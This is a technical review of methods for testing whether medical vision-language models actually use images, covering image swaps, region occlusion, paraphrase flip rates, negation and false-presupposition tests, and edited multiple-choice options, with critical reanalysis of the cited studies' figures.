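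A positive SSP also doesn't prove that a system recognized the finding. The replacement X-rays match on that finding's label but can differ in other findings, medical devices and the angle of view. When the researchers kept only the 680 questions for which all three X-rays had the same view, SSP still ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 across the four systems, so the view alone doesn't explain the result. The labels came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and its mistakes would make some correct answers look wrong.

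### Accuracy and the radiologists

MedGemma-27B-text, the text-only control, scored 55.3% on the pooled questions, higher than two of the five multimodal models. It declined 251 of the report-sentence questions, and counting all its non-answers as wrong lowers its score to 49.8%, still above both. Where every finding is present, it scored 91.8%, beating Gemma-4-26B by 4.5 points on the questions both answered. But Gemma-4-26B led by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy on the 1,976 questions that need the X-ray, so pooling the questions had hidden much of the benefit of seeing the image.

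Two radiologists answered a balanced set of 200 questions and scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored 50.0% to 73.0%. The radiologists viewed the X-rays at 512 × 512 pixels and the systems at 224 × 224, which may explain part of the gap. All three radiologists in the study also read a second set of 80 X-rays, in which the finding asked about was always present, and scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% on this set by always answering Yes, so any comparison with doctors needs to include X-rays without the finding.

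### What blacking out a region adds

Swapping the X-ray can show that an answer depends on it, but can't show which part matters. Blacking out the region a radiologist marked tests whether the answer depends on that region. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma-4-26B's and 17.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's.

A black box can change a model's answers wherever it is placed, so the comparison needs a second box of the same size elsewhere in the image. Gemma-4-26B changed 3.0% of its correct answers when this second box was in a far corner, but 9.6% when it covered a comparable part of the chest, usually the mirror image of the marked region. The box over the chest is the fairer control for most findings, although a mirrored box can hide real evidence when a finding affects both lungs.

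A system can use the image and still have a low rate. The vision-only reference had the highest SSP but changed only 6.3% of its answers when the marked region was blacked out, probably because it found evidence elsewhere. Two radiologists reviewed 120 sampled boxes, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that only 47 did. In the balanced set, one radiologist changed 38.4% of correct answers when the marked region was hidden and the other changed 13.3%, so there is no obvious target rate for a model.

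A model's confidence could not replace these tests. The systems that use the image were on average slightly less confident in correct answers that depended on the marked region than in correct answers that did not. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 82.3% confidence in the first group and 93.5% in the second.

### Random swaps after reinforcement learning

Many medical benchmarks lack the labels that matched swaps require. Zafar and colleagues instead used random swaps to compare three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained by reinforcement learning on text-only medical questions, and one trained on questions with images. They took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks (PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD) and ran each question separately with its real image, a gray canvas and a random image from the same benchmark. The gray canvas is a blind test and has the drawbacks of blank images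 discussed earlier.

Their main measures are:

visual reliance = accuracy with real images − accuracy with shuffled images

image sensitivity = P(answer with real image ≠ answer with shuffled image)

ungrounded visual claims = P(the reasoning makes a visual claim and the answer stays the same after shuffling).

Accuracy with shuffled images is scored against the original answer key. To detect visual claims, a program looks for observational words such as "shows" or "irregular" in statements that go beyond what the question says. The third measure is a share of all responses. Dividing by only the responses with visual claims raises the image-trained model's figure from 43% to 60.9%, so evaluators need to say which denominator they use.

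| Measure, averaged over four benchmarks | Original model | Text-only training | Training with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with real images | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy lost with a gray canvas | 13.0 points | 11.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Visual reliance | 12.7 points | 10.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Ungrounded visual claims | 38% | 40% | 43% |

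After training with images, accuracy rose by 2.3 points while image sensitivity fell by 8.4. Zafar and colleagues conclude that this training improves accuracy while weakening the use of images. Treating the results as independent samples of 400 questions gives each difference a 95% margin of error of roughly 7 points. The fall in sensitivity is somewhat larger than this, but the gain in accuracy, about nine questions, could easily be chance.

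The fall in sensitivity also overstates the loss of useful reliance, because the measure counts every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another. Zafar and colleagues separately report how often the real image turned a wrong answer into a correct one, and how often it did the reverse. Subtracting both from image sensitivity leaves the wrong-to-wrong changes, which fell from about 7.4% to 3.3% of questions. That fall accounts for roughly half of the 8.4-point drop in sensitivity. On VQA-RAD, visual reliance rose from 9 to 17 points while sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%, so the image-trained model changed fewer answers but gained more from the right image.

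Results for single benchmarks are weaker still, because each has only 100 questions. On PathVQA, the text-trained model scored 56% with the real images and 65% with shuffled ones. The 95% interval for its visual reliance runs from −21 to 5 points, so this does not show that the wrong images helped. The intervals for the other two models also include zero. Zafar and colleagues call these results strong evidence of text shortcuts, but the original model's interval reaches 13 points, so the test was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from the correct image.

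### When an unchanged answer is correct

Zafar and colleagues interpret the image-trained model's sensitivity of 39.8% to mean that the other 60.2% of its answers ignore the image. That doesn't follow, because two images can have the same correct answer. Suppose a question asks about a fracture and 10% of the X-rays in the benchmark show one. If a share p of the images has the finding, the correct answer changes after a random swap with probability

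2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

A perfect model would therefore keep its answer 82% of the time. Its visual reliance would be only 18 points, because the old answer key would still be right for 82% of the shuffled images. It could also count as making ungrounded claims if it correctly described intact bones in both X-rays.

Random swaps can also leave a question with no sensible answer. In one of Zafar and colleagues' examples, the shuffle replaced an abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray for the question "Is the liver normal?" The image-trained model answered that a chest X-ray is not suitable for judging the liver. The text-trained model gave a similar warning but still answered that the liver appeared normal. Keeping that answer was a failure, but the answer key has no correct response for the new pair.

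Label-matched swaps replace an image with one that has either the same label or the opposite label. A perfect reader would change every answer after an opposite-label swap and none after a same-label swap. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about 14% of its correct answers in both cases. With random swaps alone, that rate could also have come from a perfect reader of a finding present in about 8% of X-rays, but the matched swaps rule this out.

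The method needs a label for the relevant finding on each image, but it doesn't need marked regions or access to the model's weights. For open-ended questions, the evaluator can follow the VQA v2 procedure by choosing a new image for which the question still makes sense and having people answer the question for that image. If that is too expensive for the whole benchmark, a smaller set with checked answers is more useful than a large set of randomly swapped images scored against the original answers.

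## Rewording the question without changing its meaning

Unlike an image swap, which keeps the question and changes the image, a paraphrase test keeps the image and the correct answer and changes only the question's wording. An answer that comes from the image should stay the same, but one that depends on the wording may change.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, give an example from MedGemma-4B. They asked about the same chest X-ray in two ways and recorded the margin,

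m = log p(Yes) − log p(No).

For "Is there pleural effusion?" the margin was 8.75, which makes Yes about 6,300 times as probable as No. For "Is pleural fluid present?" it was −0.625, which makes No almost twice as probable as Yes. The two questions mean the same thing, so one of the answers is wrong whatever the X-ray shows.

A flip can therefore reveal an error without an answer key. It shows that the wording influenced the answer, but not that the model ignored the image. If the signs on an X-ray are faint, a model that does read it may have a margin near zero, so even a slight effect of the wording can change its answer. The margin can also change a lot without a flip. On 158 yes-or-no questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan found flips on 14.6% and an average change in margin of 1.63. They recommend reporting both.

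### Running a paraphrase test

1. Write several paraphrases of each question, by hand or with a language model.
2. Check that each paraphrase has the same correct answer as the original for every possible image.
3. Label each one by the type of change, such as a synonym or a new sentence structure.
4. Run all the wordings on the same image with the same settings and no random sampling.
5. Count the flips, and count separately how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

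A reworded question must have the same answer as the original for every image, not just the one being tested. "Is there a dog?" and "Is there an animal?" have the same answer for a photograph of a dog but different answers for a photograph of a cat, so a model may have good reason to treat them differently.

The test goes back to VQA-Rephrasings, a dataset that Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*. They took 40,504 questions from VQA v2 and had people reword each one three times so that the known answer stayed correct. In a second round, people checked the 121,512 rewordings and flagged 1,320 that were ungrammatical or could have a different answer from the original question. These were then rewritten.

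Shah and colleagues score the results by consensus. For a question with n wordings, of which the model gets c right, the consensus score is the share of all groups of k wordings in which every answer is right:

CS(k) = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If a model gets three of four wordings right, CS(1) is 75%, CS(2) is 50%, CS(3) is 25% and CS(4) is zero. Pythia, whose ensemble won the 2018 VQA challenge, averaged 39.49% on CS(4). An older model, MUTAN, was 59.08% accurate on the original questions and 46.87% on the rewordings, and its CS(4) was 32.76%. Consensus combines accuracy with stability, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores zero. Its flip rate would also be zero, although there that is the best possible result.

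Some tests that vary the question do not use paraphrases. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each of 540 images. They describe phrasing as the controlled variable. The model's own accuracy fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9% on those it had written from the image alone. But the new questions ask for different things. Another model, Claude, rated their difficulty at 3.64 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, compared with about 2.50 for the originals, and reviewers corrected 42.8% of the reference answers in the hardest set. The fall in accuracy therefore combines the effects of wording and difficulty and cannot measure either one separately.

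Changing the answer format is a borderline case. *Tinted Frames* (2026) took open-ended questions that a model had answered correctly and recast them as yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. On the GQA benchmark, three models then answered more than 15% of them incorrectly. Because every open-ended answer had been correct, any inconsistency between formats could only lower accuracy.

### Flip rates on PSF-Med

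In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) built a paraphrase test with 26,850 questions about 9,785 chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases of each question. GPT-5-mini then kept only the paraphrases it judged would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. This left 92,856 paraphrases, an average of 3.5 per question. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict as GPT-5-mini on 458 of 500 sampled pairs.

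Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than review by radiologists, which Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge would strengthen the validation. For example, one of their flips depends on treating "Does this show atelectasis?" and "Is there evidence of lung collapse?" as equivalent. But "collapsed lung" is also a common name for a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, and their own list of synonyms uses it that way. A model could therefore reasonably answer the two questions differently.

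The table gives the percentage of individual paraphrases that changed each model's answer. Two of the models are versions of MedGemma-4B that the researchers fine-tuned to answer paraphrases consistently.

| Model | Accuracy, MIMIC-CXR (US) | Flips, MIMIC-CXR | Flips, PadChest (Spain) | Flips, VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | 84.3 | 3.3 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
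| MedGemma-4B, five layers fine-tuned | 89.9 | 4.2 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 88.3 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 82.9 | 9.9 | – | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 76.7 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | – | 11.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| CheXOne | 65.4 | 13.3 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| RadFM | – | 36.8 | 27.0 | – |

A model that flipped less could still be less accurate. The version with all layers fine-tuned flipped least on MIMIC-CXR, but its accuracy on PadChest was 40.0%, compared with 59.0% for the original MedGemma-4B. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 19.3% and 22.8% of MIMIC-CXR paraphrases, but they were tested only on the 500 questions on which models had flipped most, so their rates are not comparable with those of the other models.

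The type of change made a large difference in one case:

| Type of change | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| How specific the question is | 7.2% |
| Synonyms, such as "enlarged heart" for "cardiomegaly" | 7.7% |
| Sentence structure | 8.3% |
| Scope or quantity | 10.4% |
| Negation pattern | 39.4% |

Sadanandan and Behzadan describe the negation group as changes of framing that keep the meaning, such as "Can X be identified?" for "Is there X?" But they report that GPT-5-mini rejected 93.3% of negation paraphrases, while a table of the filtered benchmark still lists 16,714 of them. For that many to remain at that rejection rate, GPT-4 would have had to generate about nine negation paraphrases for every question in the benchmark, but it generated only five or six paraphrases per question across all types. The 39.4% may therefore include many pairs that the filter classified as different in meaning.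 Without this group, the rates differ by about three points.

### What a flip rate counts

If only one of a question's four paraphrases changes the model's answer, the flip rate for that question is 25% when computed per paraphrase. It is 100% when computed per question, because a question counts as flipped if any paraphrase changes the answer.

The per-question rate rises with the number of paraphrases even if the model stays the same. If each of n paraphrases flips the answer with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip is

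1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of flipping the answer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% with four paraphrases and 40% with ten. Sadanandan and Behzadan report the same pattern for MedGemma-4B on MIMIC-CXR. In this analysis, 4.8% of individual paraphrases flipped the answer.

| Paraphrases per question | Questions with at least one flip | Expected if flips were independent |
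|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.4% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 18.2% | 21.8% |

The observed rates are lower than they would be if flips were independent, so flips tend to cluster on the same questions. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found stronger clustering when they asked three models for the color of an object, using an original question and seven rewordings. Answers to the rewordings matched the answer to the original 93.9% of the time. If the answers had flipped independently, all eight would have agreed in about 64% of cases, but they agreed in 81.7%.

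The per-paraphrase rate also depends on which wording counts as the original. If one of five wordings gets a different answer, this rate is 25% if that wording is a paraphrase and 100% if it is the original. In both cases, the per-question rate is 100% and the pairwise rate is 40%, because four of the ten pairs of wordings disagree. On 500 PSF-Med questions, the pairwise rate correlated with the per-question rate (r = 0.94) and ranked the models in the same order, so choosing between these two measures made little difference there.

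Accuracy can stay the same even when a model changes many of its answers. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reworded multiple-choice questions about pathology slides, which show tissue under a microscope. Four systems changed their answers on 8% to 23% of the questions, but none changed measurably in accuracy, because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. SlideChat, the most stable of the four, changed a quarter of its answers when the researchers changed only the sentence that introduced the question.

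Ordinary paraphrases are also a fairly easy test. *PARC* (2025) found that models handle simple rewording better than prompt changes that alter the expected answer. A low flip rate on synonyms is therefore weak evidence about how a model handles harder changes.

### An internal feature linked to phrasing

Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder on MedGemma-4B to find out what changes inside the model when a paraphrase flips its answer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features, here about 77 out of 16,384. They collected 158 cases in which a paraphrase clearly changed the answer and compared the features before and after the rewording. Feature 3818, in the 17th of 34 layers, was consistently among those that changed most. In the pleural effusion example, its activation went from 0 to 268.

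They then subtracted the change in this feature from the model's state while it processed the paraphrase. This recovered 44.8% of the lost margin on average and reversed 23 of the 158 flips. The same subtraction hardly affected the margin in 158 cases without a flip. The feature therefore helps cause some flips, but most remained after the subtraction.

It is less clear what the feature represents. In *PSF-Med*, the researchers interpret it as a response to formal wording, reporting values above 280 for "Is X present?" and below 50 for "Does this show X?" In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA*, they conclude that it separates questions about presence from questions about ruling something out, reporting 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and zero for "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" The two papers therefore report conflicting values for nearly the same "Does this show" question. Neither interpretation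 easily explains the pleural effusion example, where both questions are fairly formal and ask about presence.

An evaluator can use the feature without settling this. Setting the feature to zero for every question (clamping) had the following effects on MIMIC-CXR, with flip rates given per question.

| Method | Flip rate | Accuracy | Same answer with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.6% | 78.2% | 66.4% |
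| Clamp Feature 3818 | 10.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% |
| Rewrite questions in a standard form | 12.4% | 77.6% | 65.9% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 62.4% |

Clamping removed about a third of the flips and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Clamping an unrelated feature of similar strength changed almost nothing. The answers also became slightly more dependent on the image, so the model did not become more stable by ignoring it. On PadChest, the flip rate fell from 42.4% to 33.8%.

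The standard form was "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" If the conversion had turned every wording of a question into the same sentence, a model without random sampling could not have flipped its answer. The flip rate was still 12.4%, so the conversion often failed, partly because it left questions unchanged when it did not recognize a finding.

### Stable answers without the image

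A model that ignores the image can be perfectly consistent across paraphrases. In one training run, Sadanandan and Behzadan rewarded MedGemma-4B only for giving matching probabilities to paraphrases of the same question. It learned to answer Yes to every question, which made it almost perfectly consistent but reduced its accuracy to chance.

SlideChat shows how this can happen in a released system. Zhang and colleagues gave it 1,227 questions about pathology slides, and it answered 74.82% correctly with the slides and 74.41% without them, a difference of five questions. Giving it the wrong slides made no measurable difference. The language model SlideChat was built from scored 43.52% without slides, close to the 40.7% it would have got by always choosing the most common letter. SlideChat had evidently learned the patterns in its training questions, and an evaluator who looked only at accuracy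 and paraphrase flips would have ranked it highly.

The main example in *PSF-Med* is MedGemma-27B, which kept 85.0% of its answers when a blank image replaced the X-ray. It may still have used the X-ray for some of those answers, because a model can correctly find nothing wrong in an X-ray and also say No to a blank image. But MedGemma-4B kept only 66.4%, and it changed its answer more often than MedGemma-27B when given another patient's X-ray (30.8% against 19.6%).

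Sadanandan and Behzadan go further and propose a trade-off, in which models that use the image more are also more sensitive to wording. Their evidence is that MedGemma-27B flipped less than MedGemma-4B. However, their two tables rank the models in opposite order:

| Model | Flip rate, all filtered questions | Flip rate, presence questions | Same answer with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7% | 18.2% | 66.4% |
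| MedGemma-27B | 10.6% | 9.4% | 85.0% |
| CheXagent | – | 28.1% | 71.2% |

All these results are for MIMIC-CXR. The filtered rates are per paraphrase and the others appear to be per question, but this is unlikely to explain the reversal. With equal numbers of paraphrases, a per-question rate cannot be lower than the per-paraphrase rate on the same questions. In a third table, MedGemma-27B's rate on MIMIC-CXR is 8.1%, below its per-paraphrase rate of 10.6%, so the filtered rates and the others probably cover different questions. The comparison in the middle column covers 2,499 questions about whether a finding is present, but only 956 such questions from MIMIC-CXR remained after filtering.

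The trade-off disappears with the filtered rates, because MedGemma-27B was both less stable under rewording and less dependent on the image. CheXagent does not fit the proposal well either, since it flipped most often but kept more of its answers with a blank image than MedGemma-4B did. These results support only the narrower conclusion that a low flip rate does not show that a model uses the image. Testing for a trade-off would require measuring flips and image use on the same questions in many more models.

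### Four combinations of stability and input reliance

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, classify each question by combining a paraphrase test with a blind test:

| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer to every wording** | Ideal | Dangerous |
| **Answer varies with the wording** | Fragile | Worst |

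The classification takes one more run per question than a paraphrase test, and it separates cases that a flip rate combines. These are the percentages for five models on PadChest:

| Model | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 9.3 | 47.9 | 9.1 | 33.8 |
| The same, five layers fine-tuned | 2.7 | 25.6 | 53.8 | 18.0 |
| The same, all layers fine-tuned | 15.4 | 6.0 | 60.7 | 17.8 |
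| LLaVA-Rad | 0.0 | 0.7 | 98.5 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-Rad, fine-tuned | 29.9 | 5.2 | 44.7 | 20.2 |

The last four models were unstable on far fewer questions than MedGemma-4B, but all had a much larger Dangerous share. LLaVA-Rad flipped on only 1.5% of the questions and was 82.6% accurate, yet 99.3% of its answers stayed the same without the image. Removing the X-ray usually changed its probabilities, but not enough to change the answer.

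The labels need careful interpretation, because an answer that stays the same without the image can be correct. The right answer to 81% of these questions is Yes, so a model that read X-rays perfectly but said Yes whenever the image was missing would give the same answer with and without the image on 81% of the questions. All of these would count as Dangerous. LLaVA-Rad is well above that level, but the fine-tuned MedGemma models are below it.

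The "Ideal" label can be just as misleading. MedGemma-4B had 80 Ideal answers on PadChest, but only about five were correct. Because the questions are yes-or-no, a wrong answer that changed when the image was removed must have become right, so the X-ray turned about 75 right answers into wrong ones. Input reliance requires the answer to change in the right direction, which removing the image does not test. If labels are available, an evaluator can replace the blind test by swapping in an image with the opposite label, and call a question reliable only if the answer is correct for both images in every wording.

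Across ten combinations of model and dataset, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a correlation of −0.89 between the flip rate and the Dangerous share. Part of this is arithmetic, because a question that flips cannot count as Dangerous. A fairer comparison replaces the Dangerous share with the share of all answers that stay the same without the image, whether or not they are stable under rewording. The published counts give a correlation of −0.83 for this comparison, so arithmetic is not the whole explanation. But the correlation weakens to about −0.5 without the two most extreme cases, and the remaining eight come from only five related models.

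### Rewording aimed at the prior

Fang and colleagues looked for rewordings that would lower p_ling, their score for how strongly the text alone favors the wrong word, and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to what the image shows. In the mushroom caption, the new wording "in front of her" changed the answer from "nose" to "face". Ordinary paraphrases are written without predicting how the answer will change.

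A change in the predicted direction is more informative than an ordinary flip. Because the photograph was the same both times, the change shows that the model could use it well enough to answer once the wording no longer favored the wrong word. The method requires access to the model's word probabilities, which many commercial systems do not provide.

The ten published examples, all from one Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, differ in how much the text still favored the wrong word after the change. Four of them show the range:

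| Wrong word → correct word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| nose → face | 0.998 | 0.148 |
| paddle → dog | 0.940 | 0.007 |
| corn → baby | 0.996 | 0.885 |
| tube → child | 0.953 | 0.867 |

In five of the ten examples, the text alone still made the wrong word more probable than the right one, but the model chose the right one when it also had the image. The prior only had to become weak enough for the image to outweigh it.

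The way Fang and colleagues selected these cases limits what we can conclude from them. A language model proposed rewordings that changed only adjectives, verbs or prepositional phrases. The researchers kept a rewording only if it lowered the score, expressed the same visual facts, and the tested model still answered the separate questions about the image correctly. They collected 100 pairs this way for each of five models, using several captions of the same image when a model had too few suitable errors.

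They do not report how many candidates they discarded or how often the final answer changed across the 500 pairs, so the method's success rate is unknown. They present the pairs only as proof that such cases occur. Even in these cases, the new wording may have helped for reasons other than a weaker preference for "nose". For example, "in front of her" might itself make "face" easier to predict.

To measure how often the method works, an evaluator would need to choose the errors and the number of rewordings per error in advance, and include every valid rewording in the results. Some rewordings should leave the score unchanged, to show how often just changing the wording corrects an answer. The evaluator should also reword questions that the model originally got right, because rewording may correct some answers but make others wrong.

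## Changing the question or options so that the shortcut fails

A model can pass a paraphrase test by always giving the same answer. An adversarial rewording changes the question or options so that a model relying on the text alone should fail. The examples below assume a chest X-ray with a left pleural effusion and no pneumothorax.

| Change | Before | After | A model relying on the text | A model reading the X-ray | Other causes of failure |
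|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired question about an absent finding | "Is there an effusion?" | The same, plus "Is there a pneumothorax?" | Says Yes to both | Says Yes, then No | The finding is hard to see |
| Negation | "Is there an effusion?" | "Is the chest free of effusion?" | Repeats Yes | Changes to No | The model misreads negation |
| False presupposition | "Which side is the effusion on?" | "Which side is the pneumothorax on?" | Names a side | Says there is no pneumothorax | The prompt demands a side |
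| Shuffled options | A. Effusion, B. Pneumothorax, C. Pneumonia | A. Pneumonia, B. Effusion, C. Pneumothorax | Keeps the letter, if it relies on position | Chooses effusion both times | Random variation |
| Replaced distractors | Effusion, pneumothorax, pneumonia | Effusion, gallstones, ankle fracture | May change its answer, if the old options gave clues | Still chooses effusion | A new option is also correct |
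| Added "unknown" | Effusion, pneumothorax, pneumonia | Effusion, pneumothorax, unknown | Names a disease even without the X-ray | Chooses "unknown" only without the X-ray | The prompt demands a diagnosis |
| Contradicting text | "Is there an effusion?" | "A note rules out effusion. Is there one?" | Says No | Says Yes | The model has reason to trust the note |

A model can pass several of these tests without the X-ray. If it predicts an effusion from the text alone, it can answer Yes to "Is there an effusion?" and No to "Is the chest free of effusion?" and be right both times. Evaluators therefore also need to run the edited questions without the image, or with a second image for which the correct answers reverse.

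### Pairing a real finding with an absent one

In *Worse than Random?*, Yan, He and colleagues (2024) built ProbMed, a set of 57,132 yes-or-no questions about 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRIs. They paired each question about something the image shows with one about a randomly chosen organ, type of scan, condition or position that should be absent. As with paired images, a model that always answers Yes fails every pair.

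They also tried the method on VQA-RAD, writing a counterpart with the answer No for each of 118 test questions whose answer was Yes. The table gives percentages for five of the 12 models.

| Model | VQA-RAD, each answer | VQA-RAD, both right | ProbMed, each answer | ProbMed, both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 55.1 | 76.3 | 55.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.1 | 44.9 | 75.1 | 55.1 |
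| GPT-4V | 58.5 | 33.9 | 75.7 | 55.3 |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5 | 48.3 | 15.3 | 68.4 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA-Med-v1 | 43.2 | 3.4 | 52.3 | 17.9 |

Yan and colleagues report an average drop of about 30 points on VQA-RAD. Both columns are based on the same answers, and random guessing would produce a 25-point drop, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much harder the new questions were. Comparing the paired score with 25%, the score expected from random guessing, is more useful.

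LLaVA-Med-v1 got both answers right in 4 of the 118 pairs, one right in 94 and neither in 20. Its main problem was giving the same answer to both questions. GPT-4o got both right in 65 pairs, one in 35 and neither in 18. In those 18 pairs, it failed to say Yes even when Yes was correct, so a habit of saying Yes cannot explain the errors. It may have misread the image or the question, because many of the VQA-RAD counterparts simply negated the original.

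The phrase "worse than random" in the title refers to results on specialized questions about conditions and positions. For these questions, an image counted as a success only if the model answered every question in a category correctly. On ProbMed as a whole, the three commercial models scored more than twice the chance rate for pairs.

Low scores on these pairs are also weak evidence that a model relies on text, since poor vision could cause them. Yan and colleagues gave open models GPT-4o's descriptions of the images, which improved performance by 9.44% on average, and concluded that poor vision was a main bottleneck. Choosing absent findings at random could also leave a cue. ProbMed's chest X-rays have 1,418 different condition names. If each name were equally likely to serve as an absent finding, the answer to a question about a common condition would usually be Yes, and a model could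 learn this without seeing an X-ray.

### Negation and false presuppositions

Later medical tests focus on negation. *SpaceVLM* (2025) describes one from the NegBench benchmark, in which a model chooses between a caption such as "This image shows Lung Opacity" and a negated version. A model that ignores the word "not" can barely distinguish the two captions, so it will score close to 50% however well it detects the opacity.

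In *Bi-MCQ*, Kim and Lee (2026) retrained a model to handle negated statements and tested it on four chest X-ray datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). On negated statements, the retrained model's AUC was up to 0.47 higher than that of CARZero, a leading model used without further training. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, CARZero scored at most 0.53 in that case. Kim and Lee attribute the weakness to the usual training method, which treats negation as a small change in wording rather than a reversal of meaning. However, CARZero matches images with text instead of generating answers, so chatbots may not have this weakness to the same degree.

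*NAST* (2026) introduces MedNeg-Bench to separate trouble with negation from trouble with images. The benchmark describes the same condition with and without a negative word, such as "no pneumonia" and "aerated lungs", while keeping the image the same. If a model accepts the second description but rejects the first, the negation is a likely cause. But the two phrases are not equivalent for every X-ray, because a collapsed lung can lack air without pneumonia. Evaluators therefore need to choose such pairs as carefully as they choose paraphrases.

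When a question presupposes something false, the correct response is to reject the presupposition. For example, if an X-ray shows no pneumothorax, a model asked which side the pneumothorax is on should say that there isn't one, and the instructions must allow that response. The test also needs questions with true presuppositions, because otherwise a model that rejects every question would get a perfect score.

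If the model names a side for a pneumothorax that isn't there, the evaluator can ask separately whether one is present. A model that answers No probably had the visual information but accepted the first question's false premise. If it answers Yes, it may have misread the X-ray or relied on the text both times. Testing it on an X-ray that does show a pneumothorax would help to distinguish these two explanations.

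### Editing the options of medical exam questions

Gu and colleagues posted *The Illusion of Readiness* in September 2025 and later revised it. The results below come from the revised preprint, which tests six models. In June, the cardiologist Topol (2026) announced a *Nature Medicine* paper that appears to be the journal version. The announcement lists Claude 3.5, which is not among the preprint's six models, so the journal's results may differ.

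The preprint's blind test used multiple-choice questions from two medical journals. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from *JAMA*. Three clinicians rated the benchmarks separately and judged the *JAMA* questions mostly answerable from the text.

For the option edits, Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed can't be answered without the image. Many ask only "What is the diagnosis?" and list five diseases, so random guessing scores 20%. The table gives accuracy in percent for two models.

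| Options | GPT-5, no image | GPT-5, with image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7 | 66.3 | 37.1 | 67.4 |
| Shuffled | 32.0 | 70.9 | 33.1 | 70.3 |
| One distractor replaced by "unknown" | 42.9 | 71.7 | 45.7 | 69.7 |
| One distractor replaced | 33.1 | 69.7 | 38.9 | 72.0 |
| Two replaced | 29.2 | 73.7 | 35.4 | 73.7 |
| Three replaced | 24.3 | 86.3 | 26.9 | 82.3 |
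| All four replaced | 20.0 | 90.9 | 17.1 | 92.6 |

Gu and colleagues interpret the fall in scores without images after the options were shuffled as reliance on the options' position, but the evidence is thin. After shuffling, GPT-5 answered 10 fewer questions correctly without images and 8 more with them, and they suggest that the gain may be random. OpenAI's o4-mini had the same score without images before and after shuffling. Without images, GPT-5 kept about two thirds of its lead over chance, so the options' position cannot explain most of its score.

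In the published examples, the models mostly chose answers by disease rather than by letter. Four models each answered three questions, and in 10 of these 12 cases the model chose the same disease after it had moved to another letter. This count excludes GPT-4o, which mostly refused to answer without an image.

**Replacing distractors.** The new distractors came from other questions in the same benchmark. Without the image, GPT-5 did no better than chance once all four distractors were replaced. Its earlier advantage must therefore have depended on the original set of options. It may have memorized these published questions, or the original distractors may have contained clues because their writers chose diseases that resemble the correct one. If GPT-5 had relied on a general preference for diseases that are often correct, it would probably still have beaten chance.

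With the image, accuracy rose to about 91%, but the models did not necessarily read the images any better. A model can rule out a brain disease just by recognizing that a photograph shows skin. Replacing distractors with unrelated diseases can expose a text-only shortcut when a model is tested without the image, but it makes the test with the image easier.

**Adding "unknown".** Gu and colleagues infer from the higher scores that models treat "unknown" as a weak distractor rather than as a chance to abstain. Simple guessing would produce nearly the same result. Suppose GPT-5 can answer 22% of the questions without the image and guesses among five options on the rest, which gives its original score of 37.7%. If it never chooses "unknown", it now guesses among the four remaining options and should score about 42%, close to its actual score of 42.9%. However, o3's score without images fell by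 3.4 points.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure here. The scores count the original diagnosis as correct even when the image is missing, although the published examples mark "unknown" as correct, so a model that abstained properly would lose points. Evaluators should report how often each model chooses "unknown" with and without the image.

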